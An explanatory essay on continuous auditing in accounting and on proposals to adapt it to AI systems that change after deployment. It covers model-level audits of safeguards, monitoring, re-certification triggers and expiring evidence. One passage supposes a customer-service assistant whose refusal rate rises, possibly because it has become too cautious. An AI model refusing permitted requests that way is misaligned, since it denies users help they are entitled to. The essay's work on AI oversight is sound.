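# Continuous auditing from accounting as a model for assuring AI systems that change after deployment

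## How continuous auditing began in accounting

In an audit, someone independent compares evidence about a subject, most often a company's accounts, with criteria set in advance, and gives a conclusion to the people who rely on it. Accountants usually do this at fixed intervals, such as once a year, and each audit describes the subject as it stood on the date of the audit. In continuous auditing, software repeats the checks daily or more often, and an auditor receives the results when the events they concern happen, or soon after. The method grew out of a system for auditing telephone billing that AT&T Bell Laboratories built in the late 1980s. Since 2022, researchers have proposed using it for artificial intelligence.

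Their reason is that an AI system can change after its audit. Some systems keep learning in use. A provider can also update the model, and a company that rents it may notice only because the answers are different. Even if the model stays the same, its data, tools or settings can change. A customer-service assistant, for example, will behave differently with a new search tool and rewritten standing instructions. A system open to any of these changes is an adaptive AI system, and an audit that was accurate in January may not describe how it treats customers in March.

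Auditors knew a version of this problem long before AI. In his retrospective *The CPAS/CCM experiences*, Vasarhelyi (1996), who helped design the Bell Laboratories system, pointed out that a thoroughly tested program can develop weaknesses even after running unaltered for years. Somebody may have changed an upstream system, or a manual check that used to catch bad data before it reached the program.

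### Inside the database or beside it

Two designs date from this period, and they differ in where the auditor's software sits. *Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018), a collection that reprints the field's early papers, traces one to Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy, who in 1989 proposed an embedded audit module, which is audit code inside the company's own database application. As the application processes transactions, the module captures and stores the information an auditor needs for two kinds of test. Compliance tests check whether staff and software followed the company's controls, such as a limit on what one manager may approve, and substantive tests check whether the recorded amounts are right.

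An embedded module can catch a transaction as it happens, but the company has to let auditors put code into software its business depends on. Vasarhelyi warned that these modules can slow down a large operational system, and advised companies to install them only when they were due to rework the software anyway.

The Bell Laboratories team left the billing software almost unchanged and built a separate layer beside it, the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS). Vasarhelyi and Halper described it in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018). The team built CPAS for AT&T's internal auditors, who had surveyed their risks and concluded that the big corporate computer systems were potentially a very large exposure. Several copies of one such system might run in data centres around the country. Auditors who visited once a year would see records long after the events, and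 typically only a few days of them.

### How CPAS worked

CPAS took its data from reports that the billing system already produced. Engineers added one instruction to the mainframe's job-control files to send an extra copy of each chosen report to a collection point. Vasarhelyi describes this as the only intrusion into the application. A gateway computer checked for new reports about every ten minutes and emailed them to the auditor's workstation, where a small program written for each type of report copied the needed fields into a relational database. The auditors came to rely on the results but still asked the team to keep the original reports, mainly for their traditional audit files.

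The auditor saw the billing system on screen as a flowchart. A top-level chart showed the whole system, and each box opened into a more detailed chart of one module, with current figures beside the flows. Some of these figures were metrics, which are direct measurements taken from the system, such as the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of a severe data error, and the total dollar amount billed.

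*The coming age of continuous monitoring and auditing* (Vasarhelyi, 2011) reproduces a CPAS screen from April 1989 that plots the percentage of accounts successfully billed on thirteen processing days. The figure was 95% or higher on ten of the days, and 85%, 67% and 23% on the other three. An auditor who checked three of the thirteen days at random would have missed all three low days about four times in ten.

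Most of the audit judgment in CPAS went into its analytics, which are expected relationships among metrics. Vasarhelyi gives one for billing:

*dollars billed = value of invoices received − value of invoices failing edits ± change in retained invoices*

"Edits" here are automatic validity checks, and retained invoices are those the system holds over instead of billing. In an invented example, invoices worth $1,000,000 arrive, $20,000 of them fail the edits, and the stock of retained invoices rises by $30,000. The system should then bill $950,000. If it bills only $900,000, the shortfall is $50,000, or 5.3% of the expected amount. An alarm with a threshold of 1%, or $9,500, would go off. Since $900,000 might be an ordinary day's billing, the software can detect the error only by comparing that figure with the others.

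Analytics can also span a whole process. Vasarhelyi's example is a fictitious system for billing long-distance calls, which receives magnetic tapes of call records from other telephone companies. On average 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 call records, and a record bills at 71 cents, less a 25% discount on 47% of the traffic. Each tape should therefore lead to about $35,400 of billing. The number of tapes at the start thus predicts the billing at the end, and a gap between predicted and actual billing points to a loss in between. Such chains of calculations were later called continuity equations.

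It is hard to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. If the ratio of tapes to datasets normally stays between 1.8 and 2.8, a smaller departure deserves attention than if it normally ranges from 1.6 to 3.0. The ratio can also differ by source. In the same example, it is about 0.7 for independent telephone companies and 2.7 for the Bell companies, so a single average would be wrong for both. Vasarhelyi thought that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set good thresholds at the start and would have to learn them by running the system. Later pilots did produce very large numbers of alarms.

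Because not every departure deserves an auditor's time, the team came to favour four levels of alarm:

1. Minor alarms concerned the working of the audit system itself.
2. Low-level operational alarms went to the managers who ran the billing process.
3. Higher-level alarms went to the auditor and set off an "exception audit", an investigation of that particular departure.
4. The highest alarms warned both the auditors and top management of a serious crisis.

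Vasarhelyi calls the resulting approach audit by exception. Software runs daily the tests that an auditor would otherwise perform once a year, and the auditor steps in when something departs from its standard. This saves labour only if auditors trust the absence of alarms, which can mean either that the process is sound or that nobody thought to write a rule for what has gone wrong.

Vasarhelyi acknowledged that weakness. The team drew its rules from auditors, managers, manuals, system charts and old working papers because no single expert knew the whole system, and there was "very little validation" of the rules before they went into the software. Some auditors disliked the idea. Novices tended to ask for flowcharts and simple metrics, and wanted more analytics only after they had seen the trends on the screen. The start-up cost was probably higher than that of a traditional audit, though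 Vasarhelyi judged the resulting examination deeper and more reliable. He was assessing a prototype he had helped design, which the team tried on two very large financial systems, and he gave no count of errors caught or money saved. The retrospective is good evidence that the design could run, but it does not compare what CPAS found with what a yearly audit would have found.

All of this belonged to what the team called the "measurement" phase, in which CPAS read copies of reports, usually at the end of the day. In the planned "monitoring" phase, audit modules would run inside the audited system, check transactions as they were processed and, at the extreme, interrupt them. That would have made CPAS similar to Groomer and Murthy's design, which gave auditors a fuller view of transactions but interfered more with the audited system. As of 1996 Vasarhelyi still described this phase as a future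 step, so CPAS could check only what someone had already chosen to put in a report, and only after the fact.

### The 1999 research report

CPAS served auditors inside one company. In 1999 the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants (CICA) and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) asked what it would take for outside auditors to do something similar for investors, lenders and customers. Their joint report, *Continuous Auditing*, which accountants often call the Red Book, gave the definition that later writers start from. Under that definition, which Chan and colleagues reprint, a continuous audit enables independent auditors to give written assurance on a subject for which a company's management is responsible. The auditors give this assurance in a series of reports "issued virtually simultaneously with, or a short period of time after," the relevant events.

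The two institutes defined continuous auditing by its reports. They did not count an audit as continuous just because an accounting firm had staff at a large client for most of the year, since the public still gets only one opinion at the end. They had in mind the same high level of assurance as in an ordinary financial audit, and left aside reviews and other engagements that provide less. But the subject could be much wider than the accounts. Their examples include stock levels that a borrower has promised a bank it will maintain, on-time deliveries, air and water quality, and the effectiveness of a system's controls. Nagayoshi (長吉, 2001), in *継続監査制度確立の条件* ("Conditions for establishing a continuous audit system"), goes through the institutes' report in detail for Japanese readers.

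They set six conditions, here in the order that Nagayoshi gives:

1. The subject must suit the method, which chiefly means that software can process the underlying data with little human handling.
2. The systems that produce the information must be reliable.
3. The audit procedures must be highly automated.
4. The results, above all any exceptions and errors, must reach the auditor quickly.
5. The audit reports must come out promptly, where users can get at them.
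6. The auditors must be expert in both information technology and the subject.

The first condition is more restrictive than it seems. The institutes sorted data into three kinds. "Routine hard data" record events that need little interpretation, such as the quantity, price and delivery date of an order. "Non-routine hard data" arise irregularly or need extra work, such as a year-end stock count or a change in a customer's credit limit. "Soft data" rest on assumptions and judgment, such as an estimate of what unsold goods in a warehouse would sell for. Routine hard data suit a continuous audit much better than soft data, which suit it badly, though the institutes expected the share of data that could be audited this way to grow.

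How often an auditor can report depends on how reliable the company's systems are, how closely the audit tools are tied into them, and how frequently the automated tests run. A weekly report needs more of all three than an annual one, because the auditor has less time to investigate errors and so can tolerate fewer of them. The company must also plan and control its software changes so that they don't interrupt the flow of information or the audit.

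Frequent assurance is most useful when the data are volatile, because readers then cannot judge for themselves whether a figure is reasonable. But automated controls become worse at catching serious errors when the source, type, volume or timing of the data keeps changing. The institutes thought a continuous audit of volatile data was still possible, but that it would be harder to gather the supporting evidence in time. An adaptive AI system is likely to be a similarly volatile subject to audit.

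A continuous audit also needs a different kind of report, known in the literature as an "evergreen" report, which is always available and always current. Its conclusion is dated to the moment a reader opens it, whereas a conventional report keeps the date on which the auditor signed it. Nagayoshi expected investors to want similar assurance on demand, whenever they looked something up in a company's database. The auditor therefore has to be ready to stand behind the conclusion whenever someone might read it, and to withdraw or change it as soon as an exception undermines it.

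None of this was binding. The Canadian institute published the book in its series of research reports, according to the CiNii library catalogue, and the two bodies assumed that auditors would keep working under existing Canadian and American standards. Nagayoshi argued that Japan would have to amend its accountancy act to allow continuous auditing, because the act confined accountants to auditing financial documents. Nagayoshi also argued that Japan would have to rethink auditor independence, because outside auditors whose tools are connected to a client's systems may end up helping to produce the information they judge.

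### The 2015 update

The AICPA returned to the subject in 2015 with a volume of essays meant to update the Red Book. In the opening essay, which Chan and colleagues reprint, Nancy Bumgarner of the accounting firm KPMG and Vasarhelyi proposed a new definition. It keeps the earlier definition's timing but loosens most of its other terms. It no longer requires the auditors to be "independent" or the assurance to be "written", and it replaces the series of reports with "a continuous opinion schema". The audit may also contain predictive modules and supplement the company's own controls. An auditor might report that an account, monitored for a month, proved reliable at the 99% level, or might publish the period's exceptions, instead of stating once a year that the accounts are materially correct.

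In 2010 Vasarhelyi and two co-authors argued that the word "continuous" implied a frequency that was technically difficult and probably more than most users needed, since each part of a company's information system runs at its own pace. Bumgarner and Vasarhelyi quoted that passage in their 2015 essay and rejected it, arguing that assurance close to real time had become feasible and that opaque, distributed systems would be hard to audit any other way. They also extended an old table of computing eras and the problems each had caused auditors. For the years from 2020 they added "self-improving systems" and listed the challenge as audit work and reporting that would be slow and come too late.

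Practice had meanwhile diverged from the 1999 definition. According to Bumgarner and Vasarhelyi, external audit firms did not use continuous auditing techniques themselves but advised internal audit departments on them. Outside investors mostly continued to receive an annual opinion rather than the stream of published opinions the two institutes had imagined.

### Auditing, monitoring and assurance

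Once the checks run inside the company, the auditor's are easy to confuse with the manager's. AT&T encountered this problem early, when managers wanted the insight that CPAS gave the auditors and the company built them a system called Prometheus on the same technology. In a comparison that Bumgarner and Vasarhelyi loosely based on the two systems, both track the percentage of bills completed and check the sequence of bill numbers. The auditors use the sequence check to detect fictitious bills, while the managers use it to keep production running.

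Continuous auditing and continuous monitoring differ in who runs the checks and what the results are for. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, bases this distinction on a model of three "lines" in an organisation. Operational managers, who own the risks, form the first line. Functions such as compliance and risk management, which oversee and challenge those managers, form the second. Internal audit is the third, and gives the board and senior management an independent view. In continuous monitoring, managers and compliance staff check that their own controls operate. Continuous auditing is internal audit's own technology-based assessment of risks and controls.

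Continuous assurance is a conclusion that people can rely on, and the IIA bases it on both continuous auditing and audit tests of management's continuous monitoring. A billing department that runs the billing analytic every night and investigates the gaps is doing monitoring, however good the software is. If internal audit runs its own version and also examines how the department handled its alarms, the auditors have grounds for telling the board that billing is under control.

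Where managers monitor a process thoroughly, the IIA advises auditors to cut back duplicate tests and instead check how secure the monitoring is, who can change it, which anomalies it found and whether anyone fixed them. Where managers monitor little, auditors should do more. The guide is advice, not a mandatory standard, and it does not recommend running every test in real time. How often auditors test should depend on the risk, the business cycle, how long the tools take to set up and how much management already monitors. Tests for duplicate invoices might run daily, payroll tests every pay period, and tests of company purchase cards monthly, once the statements arrive.

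This arrangement most easily fails by compromising auditors' independence. Bumgarner and Vasarhelyi asked whether auditors who review alarms and decide how to respond are still auditing or have begun to manage, and left the question open. The IIA is stricter. It allows auditors to design a technique and hand it over to managers, but auditors who end up owning the monitoring risk having to give an independent opinion on their own work.

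## What pilots, simulations and experiments in accounting found

CPAS ran on two financial systems inside the company that built it, and its designers wrote the account of the trial. Later evidence comes from pilots in other companies, tests with planted errors, laboratory experiments and surveys. A pilot can show that auditors automated a check in a working business, but it seldom includes a comparison with a similar department that kept its old methods. Experiments include a comparison, but their participants usually respond to an invented case with little at stake.

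### Pilots in companies

The best-known pilot took place in the American internal IT audit department of Siemens, the German engineering group. Alles, Brennan and colleagues automated part of the department's work and described the process in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018, first published in 2006). The users were internal auditors, so this was continuous auditing in the sense used here, despite the word "monitoring" in the title.

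Business process controls are safeguards built into a company's ordinary work, such as a rule that nobody may both register a supplier and approve payments to it. In a company that runs purchasing, stock and accounts on one enterprise system, many of these rules are settings in the software. A program can check every day whether the settings match the correct values.

The team's software was separate from Siemens's enterprise system and had read-only access to it. This gave it more direct access to the data than CPAS, which could use only what the billing system put into its reports. It also meant that a fault in the audit software could not alter a transaction, as a fault in an embedded audit module could.

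The main question was how much of an auditor's work a program could do. The team sorted the procedures in the existing audit programme by whether they could be formalised, meaning written as exact rules. For example, a program can check whether the system demands a second approval for large payments, but deciding whether a manager had a good reason to override that rule takes judgment. Alles and colleagues concluded that people had "grossly underestimated" how much of audit procedure and judgment could be formalised.

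The team had limited freedom in design because, to save money and time, they kept close to the audit programme that Siemens had already approved, which was written for people to carry out. A single step in such a programme can mix a check of a setting with an interview about it. The team therefore had to take some steps apart and rebuild them, so automation changed the audit even where they had planned to copy it.

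*Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018) drew lessons from pilots at two major firms. According to *Designing CA/CM to fit Not-for-Profit Organizations* (Appelbaum, Kozlowski and Vasarhelyi), one firm had highly automated processes on a modern, integrated enterprise system, while the other had little automation and relied mainly on older databases. Continuous auditing worked at both, which is some evidence that it doesn't need the newest software.

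Both firms were large multinationals that wanted continuous auditing because their auditors were overwhelmed by the extra manual work created by Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This section of the 2002 American law requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. According to Appelbaum and colleagues, automation eased that load. But each pilot covered only one component of the audit, and the researchers who ran them regarded both as "emerging" rather than complete.

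Appelbaum and colleagues tried the method at two much smaller organisations, both not-for-profit professional bodies. Such bodies often have too few staff to separate duties as a larger firm would, so one person may both order goods and handle the payment. The team wrote fraud-detection rules with managers and staff, and reported a successful implementation for payroll and personnel records at one of the two bodies. This result extends the evidence to organisations without a large audit department, but it is a single case.

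In all these pilots, the evaluators were largely the people who had proposed the method. Vasarhelyi, who helped design CPAS, is an author of all three papers. This does not make the reports wrong, and they describe difficulties openly, but it makes them stronger evidence on what goes wrong in an implementation than on whether continuous auditing works better than an ordinary audit.

Siemens later used automated checks on a much larger scale. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) reported that the company had installed software from ACL in more than 250 units and planned to finish the worldwide roll-out by the end of that year. The software checked the path from purchase order to payment and flagged exceptions for immediate correction. Siemens was then under pressure from American regulators, and the stated aim was to alert executives to fraud, abuse and errors before these became public.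 Since the alerts were for executives, much of this was continuous monitoring by management.

### Alarm floods

The team at Siemens found that one of its critical tasks was to stop auditors from receiving too many alarms. This is hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose a company makes 200,000 payments a month, of which 20 are wrong. A test that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags only 1% of the sound payments will send the auditor about 2,018 alarms, of which only about one in 112 is a real error. At five minutes each, a month's alarms would take one person about four weeks of full-time work to clear.

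If a looser threshold flagged only 0.1% of the sound payments, the auditor would get around 200 false alarms, but the test might miss half of the wrong payments. Repeated tests of AI models involve the same trade-off between false alarms and missed errors.

Alles and colleagues responded at Siemens with a hierarchy of alarms and routing by role. CPAS had also graded its alarms by seriousness. A hierarchy can group related alarms under a more general one, so that an auditor who learns that someone has switched off a control need not also read a separate notice for every payment it should have stopped. Routing by role sends alarms to people according to their jobs. A missing approval might go first to the purchasing manager, and reach the auditor only if it remained unresolved.

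Both measures reduce the number of alarms that any one person sees, but somebody still has to check the false ones. Routing also raises the question of independence again, because the first person to hear of a problem may be the manager who caused it. The audit trail, the stored record of what the audit software did and found, is therefore important, and the Siemens team treated its content as part of the design.

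Alarm floods remained a problem after the pilot. According to *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, they can incapacitate an internal audit department and are a critical obstacle to adoption. The paper cites two later proposals for dealing with them. In 2012, Perols and Murthy proposed merging information from several sources before deciding what deserves attention. In 2016, Li and co-authors proposed using belief functions, a mathematical way of combining uncertain evidence, so that auditors could start with the most suspicious cases.

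### Planting errors in real records

In a pilot, nobody knows how many errors the software missed. Researchers can instead plant errors in real records and count how many the software finds. Kogan, Alles, Vasarhelyi and Wu did this in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System* (2014), using purchasing data from a large health-care provider.

The design has two layers. The first checks each record against fixed business rules and flags any violation as an exception. For example, an invoice paid without a purchase order is an exception however small the sum. The second layer, like the CPAS analytics, uses statistical models to predict how much should flow through each stage of the process, and flags values far from the prediction as anomalies. If 1,000 ordered items usually lead to about 950 deliveries within two weeks, 600 deliveries would be an anomaly even if no record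 broke a rule.

An auditor should treat exceptions and anomalies differently. An exception shows that something broke a rule, so the auditor only has to find out why and whether it matters. An anomaly may have an innocent cause, such as a strike at a supplier, so a system that relies on anomalies will produce false alarms even when its data are perfect. But a system that looks only for exceptions will miss any kind of error that no one thought to write a rule against.

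The researchers also simulated auditors investigating anomalies daily and correcting the errors at once. Prompt correction matters because the models learn from earlier data. If last week's orders contain a large uncorrected error, the prediction for this week's deliveries will be wrong too, which can hide a new error or raise a false alarm. A yearly audit comes too late to prevent that. Kogan and his co-authors concluded that continuous auditing of complete data could give better results, but only if auditors changed their practices to take advantage of it.

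Planted errors are limited evidence of how well the software detects theft, because researchers don't design them to evade detection. An employee who steals may know the thresholds and keep each theft below them.

### Experiments on managers and auditors

People may also behave differently when they know that checks are continuous. For several years the leading evidence on this was an experiment by Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler (2008), in *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*. It reportedly put 72 experienced managers under either periodic or continuous monitoring, with either short-term or long-term bonuses. The paper reported that continuous monitoring curbed one kind of profit manipulation among managers with short-term bonuses, and also made managers less willing to continue risky but viable projects.

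Neither result is reliable evidence, because the journal retracted the paper in 2015. James Hunton's university had investigated two of his other papers and found a pattern of misconduct. Investigators found many summary spreadsheets like those he had shared with co-authors, but nothing they could reasonably call original data, according to Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*. The American Accounting Association retracted 25 articles and a section of another. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) quotes its reasons, which include the co-authors' inability to show that primary data existed. The Association found no evidence that the co-authors knew of or took part in the misconduct.

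A follow-up experiment with 61 managers, *Continuous monitoring and the status quo effect* (2010), was meant to explain why monitoring made people cautious. Retraction Watch lists it as retracted too. Appelbaum and colleagues had cited both papers as work on the psychology of adoption. *Self regulation of the academic accounting literature* urges everyone who cited Hunton's retracted work to recheck their own papers and restate them where necessary. The retracted experiments are not evidence that constant checks make managers timid, although that may well be true.

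Sounder evidence on side effects comes from outside auditing. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual regardless of the penalties. It had no effect on theft, and about 10% of the students stole. Identifying coins is very different from running a division of a company, but the result is a reason to look for harm in whatever the audit software does not measure.

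Continuous audits check more often than ordinary audits and use a computer to do the checking, so if fraud falls, either difference could be the cause. Gonzalez (2012), in *When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?*, tested the two separately, comparing continuous with periodic auditing in one experiment and manual with computerised detection in the other. Gonzalez also varied whether a person or a computer communicated the findings, since an employee might fear a message from a colleague more than an automatic notice. Gonzalez and Hoffman (2018), in *Continuous auditing's effectiveness as a fraud deterrent*, studied deterrence through perceived opportunity, which is how easy a would-be fraudster thinks it is to get away with fraud. On that view, the audit deters only people who know about it and believe it would catch them.

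Barr-Pulliam tested the independence problem directly. When a company builds its audit technology in-house, the internal auditors who advised on it very often later use it in their own audits, according to Barr-Pulliam's account for the Wisconsin School of Business. The experiment varied whether auditing was continuous or periodic, and whether the company separated the advisory and auditing roles. Barr-Pulliam predicted that continuous auditing and separate roles would each reduce earnings manipulation and increase reporting of any manipulation that auditors found.

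The results depended on the kind of manipulation. Managers can distort profit through accruals, accounting entries that often rely on estimates, or through real activities, such as delaying maintenance to make a quarter look better. For real activities, either continuous auditing or separate roles made auditors more likely to report what they had found. For accruals, neither had a significant effect on reporting. Accruals resemble what the 1999 research report called soft data, which the two institutes had expected to be poorly suited to continuous auditing.

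### How many companies use it

Half of the firms that responded to a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey used some sort of continuous auditing technique, and most of the others planned to start soon, according to Alles and colleagues' paper on the two pilots.

That figure is lower when it includes only systems in full operation. Appelbaum and colleagues review surveys that accounting firms published between 2006 and 2011, including the one by PricewaterhouseCoopers. About 7% to 13% of the firms' clients had fully operational systems or tools. Another 13% to 37% had them available but weren't using them.

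Even the lower range may be too high. For a 2012 field study, Vasarhelyi and co-authors interviewed and observed internal auditors, then placed each company on a four-stage scale from traditional to fully continuous auditing. Every company fell between the first stage and the second, "emerging" stage, where auditors monitor some key controls but otherwise work much as before. Appelbaum and colleagues suspect that survey respondents confused owning a tool with running a continuous auditing system. A department that bought a data-analysis package and used it every quarter could have reported in good faith that it did continuous auditing.

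Compact's *Continuous auditing continuous monitoring* reported that adoption was still low in 2013, drawing on a survey of companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and attributed the slow progress to hesitation. These figures show that the widespread adoption expected in 2006 did not happen on time, but they are all more than a decade old and don't show how many companies have a working system today.

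The auditors in the 2012 field study said they were hindered by wavering support from management, limited access to data, limited permission to improve their tools, and too little technical training. They did not see cost as a major barrier, although small organisations did. Appelbaum and colleagues add that few suppliers designed or priced products for small organisations.

Continuous auditing also remained a practice of internal auditors, as Bumgarner and Vasarhelyi observed. Every academic case study that Appelbaum and colleagues reviewed concerned internal audit, and the accounting firms' surveys covered clients but not the firms' own practice. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Data analytics for auditors* (2015), Vasarhelyi said the profession was "still not doing very much with Big Data, yet".

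One explanation is that nobody made external auditors change. Gonzalez and co-authors, in a 2012 study that Appelbaum and colleagues discuss, found that social influence strongly affected whether companies took up continuous auditing, and suggested that adoption would lag until the auditing profession as a whole promoted it. Internal auditors also have an easier task. They can begin with one process, such as payroll, and learn from early failures, while external auditors have to be able to defend the opinions they publish.

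The pilots' and the field study's findings differ on how far regulation encourages companies to adopt continuous auditing. Alles and colleagues thought companies had shown little demand for it until Sarbanes-Oxley increased their workload, and their two pilot firms fit that account. Vasarhelyi and co-authors found no explicit link between the law and adoption in their 2012 study, though their interviewees said the technology could help them comply. Both can be right if the law gave companies a reason to automate their checks but most complied in some other way. Sarbanes-Oxley required companies to assess their controls, which they could do without continuous auditing.

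## Proposals to audit AI systems continuously, and whether the analogy holds

Accountants had discussed continuous auditing for more than thirty years before it became a research topic in AI. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) looked for work that combined the two subjects and found general calls to monitor algorithms but no established research. They defined continuous auditing of AI as "a (nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically and continuously checks whether an AI system is consistent with relevant norms and standards.

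Most of that wording comes from accounting research. The main change is that the auditor now compares the system with norms from law, ethics and social expectations. Minkkinen and colleagues left out the word "principles" because someone has to turn a principle such as fairness into a specific standard before software can repeatedly check whether a system meets it.

They then scored existing AI audit tools and frameworks on six criteria drawn from accounting definitions. An item earned one point for each criterion it met: working in near real time, repeating its checks regularly, collecting and evaluating data, running automatically, using criteria set in advance, and serving a legal requirement. Five or six points meant high suitability for continuous auditing, three or four meant medium, and anything less meant low or uncertain. In their table, 8 of the 38 items were highly suitable, 11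 were medium and 19 were low. The paper's text gives 7, 10 and 18, but the table lists every item by name, so its totals are safer to use.

The scores are a weaker measure of continuity than they seem. As Minkkinen and colleagues acknowledge, three of the criteria (data collection, preset criteria and legal requirements) apply to ordinary audits too. Two items in the top group scored five points without meeting the criterion of regular repetition, which only eight of the 38 met. The scores are also based on each publication's description, since nobody ran the tools against a live system. In 2022, few of the many ways to audit an AI system were designed to run regularly.

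### Getting the evidence out of the system

CPAS drew its evidence from reports the billing system already produced. An AI system may combine several models, databases and programming languages, and nobody may have decided which of its records an auditor will need. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details such as the operator and the applicable law from environmental permits. In the other, small health companies stored their users' data on a shared platform, where researchers could analyse it if the users consented.

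Workshops with the project partners led to four requirements. Auditors need help identifying the relevant records, a way to collect them in different formats, automatic collection and storage, and an easy way to analyse the results, since some auditors will not be programmers. AuditMAI is a blueprint for software that meets these requirements. It combines a library of audit questions, standards and metrics with a four-step process. Auditors set the scope, arrange the collection of records, collect them while the system runs, and then analyse and report the results.

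People in these projects mostly wanted to ask modest questions. Staff at the agency wanted to know the model's average confidence for each type of detail over time, which is a metric in the same sense as the number of bills issued today. On the health platform, people wanted to know whether the software had checked consent before it collected data. A program can answer both questions from a log, but neither answer shows whether the model read a permit correctly. To check that, the auditors also needed users' corrections.

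Waltersdorfer and colleagues built only part of the design, as a prototype called AuditBox, and left a full evaluation to future work. They warned that their choice of two projects could have biased the requirements.

### Matching the checks to the speed of change

Different parts of an AI company change at different speeds, so a single audit frequency would be too low for some and wasteful for others. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors examine slow-changing elements, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, including the system's settings, usage patterns, and the behaviour of the interface that connects customers' software to the model.

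Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. A material change to any of these would suspend the certificate until auditors had reviewed it. This closely resembles the "evergreen" report of 1999, whose auditors had to withdraw their conclusion once an exception undermined it. The listed conditions also define re-audit triggers, which are events that require someone to test a conclusion again.

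The weak point is the word "materially". Financial auditors have long experience in deciding how large an error must be to matter to a reader of the accounts, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger re-certification of an AI system, such as how large a change in capability. If auditors set the threshold too low, every small update will suspend a certificate, creating the equivalent of an alarm flood, and if they set it too high, customers will rely on certificates for systems that have since changed substantially.

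Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) make a narrower proposal in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. System-level audits test the controls around the model, such as access rights, logging and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and who oversees them. In their view, continuous auditing is most suitable for system-level controls and certain technical signals close to the model, and it complements periodic audits.

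Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about the model become outdated fastest, because new ways of getting around its safeguards keep appearing. But model-level audits are hard to run often because they need scarce specialists and repeated testing, so the researchers suggest doing them quarterly or half-yearly, and only where the risk justifies the burden on staff. They cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so a company audited once a year could release three between audits. For sudden problems they recommend a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance.

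### Evidence that expires

The most detailed design is also the newest. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, starts from the observation that continuous assurance does not mean rerunning every test all the time. Four activities do different jobs:

1. A calendar-based review asks whether the evidence and the permission to operate are still current.
2. Continuous monitoring shows whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold, though it cannot show that the safeguards work.
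3. A scheduled challenge tests the safeguards and the monitors themselves, with drills, forced failures or planted errors.
4. An event-triggered reassessment asks whether particular evidence still holds after a change or an incident.

Each piece of evidence carries a date by which someone must review it, a description of the exact system that produced it, and a list of the components on which it depends. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relied on that component. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

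| Size of the change | Evidence relies heavily on the component | Evidence relies on it to some extent | Evidence barely relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Still valid | Still valid |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | Still valid |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone has rerun the test.

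Srivastava describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that can issue refunds. A major update to the agent's model invalidates the evidence that the server blocks refunds above the limit. A separate test of how quickly the monitoring detects a problem remains valid because it does not depend on the model. The auditor therefore repeats only part of the work.

The scheme has two gaps. Srivastava points out that it has no rule for many small patches that add up to a large change. It also relies on someone recording each change, and a company that rents its model can record only the changes it knows about, which is a reason to test the served model repeatedly as well. Srivastava states that nobody has validated the method in practice. The refund example shows that the rules can be applied consistently, but not that they catch more problems than an ordinary review would.

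### What replaces the billing equation

The CPAS billing analytic worked because billing totals have to reconcile, but there is no similar equation that an AI model's answers have to satisfy. Suppose a customer-service assistant refuses 4% of requests on Monday and 6% on Tuesday. It may have become too cautious, or Tuesday's customers may have asked for more things it ought to refuse. An auditor cannot tell which from the two rates alone, and has to rely on statistics and a judgment about how the assistant should behave.

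This contrast is an inference from how the two methods work, and none of the proposals relies on it. Minkkinen and colleagues use different reasoning to reach a compatible conclusion, that auditors will have to adapt accounting frameworks before using them on AI. They observe that these frameworks follow business processes such as purchase orders and invoices, while an AI audit compares a system with norms. They leave open how to adapt the frameworks, including which parts of the audit to automate and whether it should cover one system or a company's whole use of AI.

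The number of tests needed for the statistical part is easy to calculate. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, an auditor needs 299 tests without a failure. For 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs 2,995. In Srivastava's refund example, 25 forced attempts without a failure are too few even to show that the rate is below 10%, using a slightly stricter calculation. The auditor can also have to restart the count after a material change to the system. CPAS didn't have this problem with its totals because it could add up every bill.

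Someone has to choose a definition for the normative part. McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, describe a fictional company that turns "fairness across demographic groups" into a requirement that error rates be statistically equivalent across them. After every modification, software can then check whether the system still meets the requirement. But another auditor might require equal approval rates instead, and the same system could pass one test and fail the other. This disagreement does not arise when accountants check whether invoices add up.

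McGregor and Hostetler call their approach "continuous assurance", but they took the idea from software engineering, where programs automatically test code whenever someone changes it. The people who check the system may work for the company that built it. In accounting, their checks would count as continuous monitoring unless an independent auditor did them.

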